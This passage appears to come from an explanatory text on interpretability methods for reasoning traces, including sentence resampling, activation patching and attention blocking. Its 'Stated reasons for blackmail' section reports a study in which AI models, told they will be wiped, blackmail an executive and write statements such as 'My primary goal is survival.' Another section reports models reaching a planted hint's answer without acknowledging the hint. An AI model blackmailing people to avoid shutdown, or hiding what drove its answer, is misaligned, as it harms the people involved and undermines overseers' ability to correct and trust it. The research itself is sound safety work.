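The two methods ranked sentences differently across the traces. Forced answers changed most after calculations. In resampling, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had larger effects than calculations or recalled facts. A calculation can be necessary for the answer and still score low in resampling, because the model would have done the calculation anyway once it had the plan. The same pattern appeared in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

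The estimates are least reliable for such predictable sentences. If nearly all the new sentences mean the same as the original, few continuations are left after step 3, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that variance is high with fewer than about ten. Even with all 100, the estimated frequency of an answer that appears half the time has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The difference between two such sets has a standard error of 7 points, so a change from 50% to 60% could easily be chance.

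### Stated reasons for blackmail

A model may also write a deleted idea again a few sentences later, so deleting it once may reveal little about its effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample again from wherever the idea returns. They call the number of rounds needed to make the idea disappear its resilience, and they measure its effect using only continuations in which it never comes back.

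Macar and colleagues applied this to a scenario that Aengus Lynch and colleagues designed to test whether models would harm their employers. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. It learns that the company will wipe it at 5 pm and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail, and their reasoning may include sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." They took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Another language model classified the outcomes.

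Statements of self-preservation were the easiest kind of sentence to remove, typically taking one to four rounds. Removing them hardly changed the outcomes. The KL divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of two to four percentage points if blackmail and no blackmail were the only outcomes and about equally likely. Sentences that formed a plan had larger effects. All kinds of sentence had seemed about equally important before the researchers excluded continuations in which the idea returned.

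This is evidence that the written statements did little to cause the blackmail, but it doesn't show that the models lacked a motive to survive. The prompt still mentioned the planned wipe after the researchers removed the statements, so the model could have acted on it without writing about it. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding, though not a definitive one, because they did not examine internal states. The larger effect of plans is not very surprising, since a plan to threaten the executive is almost a description of the blackmail.

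### Edits the model would not have written

Earlier studies often tested reasoning by inserting handwritten sentences. Macar and colleagues compared these with sentences the model itself produced when resampled at the same point, which they selected for meanings such as doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences had effects close to zero on average, as did sentences from other models or from the same model's other traces. Resampled sentences had larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail. In the blackmail traces, the model continued as if the inserted sentence were not there after 24.5% of handwritten insertions but only 11.4% of resampled ones. A handwritten edit may therefore have little effect because the sentence doesn't fit the context, even if its idea does influence the model.

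Resampling can also test whether an influence is concentrated in one place. In another experiment, the model answered MMLU questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. The researchers chose 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They put the first part of that trace into a prompt without the hint and had the model complete it 100 times. This is similar to activation patching, but it transplants text instead of internal states. The longer the transplanted part, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, so a search for a single token or sentence that carried the hint would have failed on most of these traces.

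### What each approach locates and costs

| Approach | What it can locate | Text it relies on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token test | Component and position | A prompt built for the test | One forward pass per score |
| Score of a fixed reply | Component and position | A reply chosen in advance | One forward pass per reply |
| Next-token patching | Component, at each step of the answer | The expected answer | One run per patch, or a gradient estimate |
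| Joint-token patching | Component, over all likely answers | The model's own possible replies | Too many strings to add up exactly |
| Patching, then generating | Layer and step | The model's own runs, with one state replaced | Many complete outputs per patch |
| Sentence resampling | Sentence | The model's own continuations | About 100 continuations per sentence |

The traces in Bogdan and colleagues' study averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. At 100 continuations per sentence, analyzing one trace takes about 14,400 continuations. If these average half the length of the original trace, the model must generate about 30 million tokens. Macar and colleagues name the amount of computation required as the main limitation and consider the method better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring.

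They also tried a less compute-intensive design on a model that screened job applicants. For each version of a résumé, they generated 500 traces and resampled only once from each sentence, then averaged over sentences with similar meanings. This reliably measures the average effect of a type of sentence, but not the effect of any particular sentence. In one résumé's traces, for instance, remarks that the candidate was overqualified made a rejection more likely.

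Bogdan and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't require generating new text. They blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the predictions for later sentences changed. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention aims to measure direct effects, while resampling also includes effects that pass through other sentences. Even so, the correlation is too low for one method to replace the other.

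Single-token tests give an exact score, with a gradient, from one forward pass. Scoring a fixed reply does too, and next-token patching can also be exact, but those scores depend on one wording or one expected answer. When the answer-set mass is high, a single token's score covers nearly everything the model might say at that point. Resampling covers more of what the model might write, but it gives only an estimated frequency, and because each token is chosen at random, there is no direct gradient to trace back to a component. A researcher can combine the two by resampling to find an influential sentence, then looking within it for a token whose logits are worth tracing.
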